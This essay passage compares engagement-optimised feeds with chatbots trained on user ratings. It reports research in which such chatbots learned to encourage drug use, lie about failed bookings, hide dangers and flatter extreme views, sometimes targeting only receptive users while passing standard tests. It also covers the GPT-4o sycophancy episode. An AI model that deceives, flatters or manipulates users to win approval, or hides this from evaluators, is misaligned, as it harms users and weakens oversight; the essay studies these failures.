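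Even if companies met this test for pure maximizers, that would weaken the case for Russell's remedy. A company that already knows what people want, and prefers the money, has no reason to build a machine to learn it. LeCun made a related objection, that such problems belong to law, economics and policy and have nothing to do with AI as such. Russell distinguished them from ordinary pollution because a government can measure and tax what comes out of a chimney, but it is very hard to put a price on the manipulation of people's preferences.

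The narrower thesis about machines does not depend on the corporation's role. It predicts that, with the same company and the same users, changing the measure will change the harm, as happened when Facebook changed how it treated angry reactions, and that optimizing the same measure harder will make things worse. Researchers have barely tested this on real feeds, but they have tested it on chatbots.

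### Chatbots that learn from approval

Companies train chatbots partly on human judgements of their answers, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when a chatbot is trained to win users' approval. They took a small model that had already had safety training, let it talk to simulated users, and trained it on those users' ratings. They then repeated the process with the new version, much as companies retrain recommenders on their users' behaviour.

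| Setting | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Encourage drug use, violence or theft if the user wanted to hear it |
| Travel bookings | Say that a failed booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a harmful choice | Leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |

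The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued, as Russell's thesis predicts. In the therapy setting, it appeared even when only 2% of users rewarded it. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from clues in their descriptions and gave everyone else sensible answers. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the change.

Safeguards of the kind LeCun had in mind helped only partly. Mixing in safety data had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about reservations and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

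The advice setting comes closest to Russell's account of feeds, because the chatbot earned better ratings by changing what the user did next. But Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic, because the simulated users always had a good experience after making the harmful choice. Language models supplied all the ratings, and the team did not test the chatbots on real people. Training over longer conversations was also unstable and did not produce much more harm, so the experiments provide little evidence about long-term manipulation.

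A milder failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in an A/B test liked it, and OpenAI launched it. The company finished the release on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

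*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the underlying problem is not confined to one update. The researchers searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their values. Severe cases of distorted belief, the most common severe type, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, not harm itself, and they acknowledge that some people may want to defer to a chatbot.

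*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines much worse conversations, in which chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance in 37.5% of messages. The figure comes from an unusual group of users, so it cannot be applied to chatbots in general.

In June, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on flattery and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026) reports that eight states are suing the company, partly over how ChatGPT treats vulnerable people. OpenAI's training records could provide evidence of what caused the behaviour, but the subpoena and the allegations themselves do not.

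### Where the parallel holds

In both cases, a company rewarded software for getting an immediate response that usually goes with satisfaction but was a poor guide to it in some situations. Short tests made the change look good. Chatbots also help to separate the rival explanations. A private conversation has no reposts, followers or creators competing for attention, so the network cannot be responsible for a chatbot's flattery. The GPT-4o update is also hard to explain as deliberate harm, since OpenAI withdrew it within days. Users' liking for agreement is still part of the cause, as their liking for outrage is on a feed.

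The parallel between feeds and chatbots fails in other respects. A feed can only choose among posts that already exist, while a chatbot can write whatever a particular user is most likely to reward, so it has more room to exploit that user's weaknesses. A click on a feed may also be an impulse, whereas someone who presses thumbs-up has deliberately approved of the answer. So asking people what they think, which improved some feeds, doesn't guarantee a good objective.

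Flattery is also easier to notice than the effects of a ranking formula, because users can see it in a single answer. This may be why OpenAI corrected its problem in days, while Facebook took years. It is also a reason to expect slower corrections for the targeted behaviour in the experiments, which 98% of users would never see.

OpenAI's explanation is only its own early assessment of several changes made at once. The company could measure the effect of the ratings by training two otherwise identical models, one with the thumbs-up reward and one without, and comparing their answers. No platform can run such a clean experiment on a feed, because friends and creators keep responding to the old formula.
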